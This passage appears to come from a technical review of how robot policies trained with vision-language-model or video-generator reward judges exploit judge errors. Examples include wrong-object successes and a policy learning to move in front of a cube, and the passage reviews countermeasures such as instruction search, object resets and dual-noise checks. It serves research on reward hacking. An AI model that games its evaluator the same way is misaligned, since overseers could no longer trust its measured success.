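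Singh and colleagues found that their method worked better than the more common approach of asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain. Training moves the policy towards the highest scores, so a false positive there does more damage than an uncertain classification with a middling score. With their method, a real robot learned to place a book on a shelf, push a mug onto a coaster and drape a cloth over an object, after one to four hours of practice on each task.

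The person sees only the camera image, so they would still label an illusion like OpenAI's hovering hand a success. Asking about top-scoring images also rarely uncovers a real success that the classifier scored low.

### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues left their VLM judge unchanged and searched for a better instruction to give it, a method they call Demo2Reward. In simulation, they start with three successful demonstrations and cut each into clips that all begin at the start and end at different moments. A person or the simulator labels each clip as finished or unfinished. A second VLM then receives the current instruction, a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. The search keeps the new one if it improves this score:

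$$\text{unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{finished clips accepted}$$

Both terms of the score are shares between 0 and 1. In the can task, the judge originally accepted every finished clip and 26.1% of unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. An instruction that made it always answer no would score higher, at 1. With the instruction the search found, the judge rejects every unfinished clip and still accepts 68.8% of finished ones, for a score of 1.007. Searches that reach an always-no instruction rarely find a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues run ten searches and keep the best result.

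The new instruction slightly reduced the gap between the two acceptance rates, from 0.74 to 0.69, but training went clearly better. If the judge's errors had been random, the smaller gap should have made training a little worse. Training probably improved because the original errors fell mostly on attempts in which the robot was still holding the can, so a policy could exploit them.

On tasks from MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, the new instructions raised success by up to 40%. On the real pot, the policy's success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with the hand-made gripper rule.

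The search uses no failed attempts, only unfinished portions of successful ones, so nothing in it favors an instruction that warns about the wrong object. The acceptance rates also come from the clips used in the search, so the judge may still produce false positives on new attempts. In one instruction, a blue stick was described as red, apparently because the gripper caused the VLM to misidentify its color. This improved the verdicts, but it might stop working if the camera moved.

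### Checking a judge before training

Luo and colleagues turned their reweighting rule into a check that developers can run before training. The developer runs the starting policy once, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the judge. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a real robot, a person could label that many videos by hand.

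The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full action network, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It gave a warning in five studies. Training with the judge produced more wrong-object failures than training with the true reward in those five, but not in the other four. The nine studies are not fully independent, because they cover only two tasks and four of them start from the same drawer policy.

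The check also did better than AUROC, a more familiar measure. In the drawer-task experiments where a selector chose among fixed noise patterns, the amount by which wrong-object failures outscored the average attempt had a correlation of 0.80 with the later increase in those failures, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

People can label a type of failure only if they have thought of it. If the starting policy never produces that type, there are no examples of it to score. An average score can also hide a rare attempt with a very high score, which is what matters under strong optimisation.

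### Putting the other objects back

Several simple fixes didn't work for a judge that failed the check. Training more gently only slowed the rise in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried using Robometer to score each attempt for both drawers and subtracting the wrong drawer's score, but this ranked wrong-object failures above successes because Robometer didn't distinguish between the drawers. Nor did it work to withhold the reward whenever another object moved, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

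Changing the images shown to the judge worked. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again for the same judge. If the robot opened only the upper drawer when the instruction named a different one, the new frames show the upper drawer closed. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes hardly changed (0.64 to 0.61).

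Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. On the stacking layout where training on Robometer scores had led the robot to stack the wrong cube, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the new drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

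This method requires a simulator that can move objects individually, so it can't be used with cameras or video generators. It removes only the reward for moving other objects. If the robot puts the lid beside the pot, the lid stays there in the new frames, and the judge can still misjudge them.

The reset also hides side effects from the judge, so an attempt that opens both drawers looks like a clean success. But the trained policies opened the upper drawer about as often as policies trained on true completion.

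### Teaching a generator to show failure

Xu and colleagues used their altered demonstrations, whose outcomes were verified in a simulator, both to test Cosmos Policy and to retrain it. They retrained it on the original data plus 242 verified failures and 580 altered attempts that still succeeded.

On LIBERO's Goal tasks, the best of four retrained models gave 30.2% of failures a predicted value above 0.5, down from 79.6%. The average across the four was 37.9%. The best model also missed more successes, giving 38.0% of them a value of 0.5 or below, up from 31.0%.

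Retraining is worthwhile for a developer who uses this value as the judge, even though the judge then passes fewer successes. Before retraining, it passed 69.0% of successes and 79.6% of failures, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would have trained a policy to fail more often. Afterwards it passed 62.0% of successes and 30.2% of failures, which raised the learning signal (t − f) from −0.11 to +0.32.

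A lower rate of false positives does not prove that a model has improved, because a model that always predicts failure has no false positives. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt as a failure without checking, the average value of real successes fell to 0.15, compared with 0.58 when they used verified labels.

They also compared training on 140 altered failures with training on 140 ordinary failures by a policy. The altered failures produced a gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for the ordinary ones. But the test attempts were also altered demonstrations, rather than attempts by a policy in training, which favours training on altered failures.

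After retraining on altered Goal tasks, the AUROC also rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on Spatial and from 0.47 to 0.59 on Object, but it stayed near chance on Long.

Retraining also improved the frames that Ctrl-World generated for the physical arm. Before retraining, volunteers saw success in 8 of 15 predicted videos of failed attempts. They saw it in none of the 15 from the retrained generator, though with so few videos, its true error rate could still be around 20%. Repairs made with cup recordings did not clearly help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

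Better predictions did not improve Cosmos Policy's control of a robot. Its average success on LIBERO barely changed, and in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, one retrained version opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Xu and colleagues did not use a repaired generator to train a policy by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether a policy would learn to exploit the remaining errors.

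### Shorter rollouts and a newer generator

WoVR, by Jiang and colleagues, combines three measures against errors that build up in generated video. One is to start some rollouts from recorded frames near a critical moment, particularly where the current policy tends to fail. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a rollout of only the last ten steps has about a 10% chance of containing one, compared with 33% for all 40 steps.

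They also ignore all steps after the first apparent success, because the generator often hallucinates from that point on. This doesn't help if the first success is a hallucination, since the actions leading up to it still earn the reward. Finally, they pause training once, run the improved policy in the real environment, and retrain the generator on those attempts.

On the LIBERO Spatial tasks, the full system reached 81.5% success. It reached 78.2% without the starts near critical moments and 71.0% without the generator update. If each figure came from 500 test attempts, the 3.3-point difference could be due to chance, but the 10.5-point difference would be too large to be. Jiang and colleagues did not separately test the effect of ignoring the later steps.

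A second team's results also suggest that the update matters. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran WoVR without it and reached 69.2% on Spatial, 64.0% on Goal and 49.6% on Object, which is 12, 14 and 32 points below the original system. Differences in the two teams' training may explain part of the gap.

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that updating the video generator can correct. A robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training in generated video, its policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the generator didn't accurately show what happens there. The researchers recorded the policy's real attempts, retrained the generator on them, and trained a new policy from the original starting point.

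| Real task | Before | After one round | After the update and a second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the update added only four successes per task. Because the policy started from scratch, the gain did not come from longer training. But an update covers only exploits the policy has already found, and finding them requires a real robot or an accurate simulator.

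### Generating the video twice

A video generator starts from random noise, so the same actions can produce different videos. Wang and colleagues use this variation to check successes, in a method called dual-noise verification. When the judge passes a rollout, the generator makes a second video from the same actions with new noise, and the judge evaluates that video too. If the second video fails, the rollout gets an advantage of zero and has no effect on the policy. If this happens to more than two of a group's eight rollouts, the method discards the whole group.

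Repeating the check removes random errors but not recurring ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the generator and judge together pass 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Their errors on successes are random each time. If their errors on failures are also random, each of the 80 failures has a new 10% chance of passing on every check. If those errors recur, the same eight failures pass every time.

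| Videos that must all pass | Rewarded successes | Rewarded failures, random errors | Rewarded failures, recurring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | almost 0 | 8.0 |

If errors are random, checking a second video raises the share of real successes among rewarded attempts from 69% to 95%. If errors recur, the check lowers the share to 67% because it discards some real successes but no false ones. Checking five videos lowers it to 60%.

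In Wang and colleagues' tests, the check raised the average success rate by 2.9 points with the basic generator and by 2.6 points with the version given ten demonstrations per group of tasks. Success improved in all four groups of tasks with both generators. The largest gains (5.0 and 5.8 points) were on long tasks, where random errors have the most time to build up. The check made video generation take about 1.3 times as long.

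The check helped little where one of the models was poor. On the Object tasks with the basic generator, success fell from 53.2% after 10 training steps to 46.0% after 20 without the check, and from 49.0% to 47.2% with it. The 1.2-point difference after 20 steps could be due to chance. The most likely reason the check helped so little is that the generator made the same mistakes in both videos.

### Discounting doubtful frames

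Comparing generated video with real recordings can catch recurring errors. Chen and colleagues replay recorded actions in the generator and compare each eight-frame segment with the real recording. Their score averages four measures: similarity of image features, depth, motion and image quality. They then train a second network to predict this score from the generated frames, the actions and two earlier images, so that they can also score segments with no real recording. On 50 human-labelled segments, the network separated hallucinated from accurate ones with an AUROC of 0.94. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, so the hallucinated segments tended to have higher image quality than the accurate ones.

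During training, the network's hallucination score H, from 0 to 1, reduces the judge's reward R:

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

With α = 0.3, the discount raised success after 200 training steps by 8.0 points on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and 2.6 on Object, but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal. A stronger discount, α = 1, raised success on Goal to 66.2%, which is 2.2 points higher than with no discount. Chen and colleagues state in one place that they chose α separately for each group of tasks and in another that they kept it at 0.3. Their main results match the fixed value. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

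With GRPO, the discount does nothing when a hallucinated success is the only success in its group, which is most likely on tasks that the policy can't yet do. If only one of eight rollouts earns a reward, its advantage is about +2.47 whether the reward is 1 or 0.7, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the reward. The discount does help if another rollout earns the full reward. The advantage of the hallucinated success then falls from 1.62 to 1.21, and that of the real one rises to 1.96.

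Under dual-noise verification, if a group's only successful rollout fails in its second video, every rollout in the group gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group. Chen and colleagues' score is also an average of visual measures, so, like PSNR, it may barely change when a lid is misplaced.

### A judge inside the generator

Judges trained on camera images can misread the smears and distortions in generated video. Liu and colleagues avoid this mismatch by building the judge into the generator. The generator first produces a compressed representation of the video and then turns it into frames. A small added network reads the same representation and predicts the reward at each step. Both parts train together on the loss

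$$L = L_{video} + \lambda \sum_t (\hat{r}_t - r_t)^2$$

where r_t is the true reward, r̂_t is the predicted one, and λ sets how much the reward error counts. The training data for each new task contains around 50 successes and 50 failures, many of them near misses. The table shows how often the frames or the verdicts matched the true outcome, with 50 test videos per task.

| | LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Real robot |
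|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, full system | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Frames, trained without the built-in judge | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Frames, trained without near misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Verdicts of the built-in judge | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Verdicts of Qwen3-VL on the same frames | 84% | 58% | 84% |

Training the judge also made the frames more accurate, probably because the shared representation had to encode whether the robot had really gripped the object. The built-in judge beat Qwen3-VL on all three tasks, but Qwen3-VL had not been trained on them.

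These figures don't separate false positives from missed successes. If half the videos showed failures and every error were a false positive, 88% agreement would mean that 24% of failures earned a reward.

The built-in judge removes the mismatch, but it probably shares the generator's remaining errors. In the earlier example with the smeared lid, a failure earned a reward with probability 0.216. A judge whose verdict always matched the outcome the generator produced, even when the frames were smeared, would reduce this to 0.1, the share of failures that the generator turns into successes. To do better, the judge would have to detect failures that the frames show as successes, which is possible in principle because it trains on true outcomes and the representation can contain information about the actions that isn't visible in the frames.

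There is little sign that the built-in judge catches errors in judgments made from the frames. Over eight tasks, judgments from the frames matched the true outcome in 88.5% of videos on average, and the built-in judge matched it in 87.25%. Both tended to be less accurate on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.87. Some tasks may be harder for both, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often both were wrong about the same video. But the built-in judge did not stop the policy from learning to move in front of the cube.

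Developers who replace an outside judge lose a second check on frames that look wrong. They lose no protection against hallucinations with no visible flaws, because an outside judge would accept those too. They could keep an outside VLM and give a reward only when both judges agree that the task succeeded, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. With a VLM that is right about only 58% of the videos for one task, this could discard many real successes.
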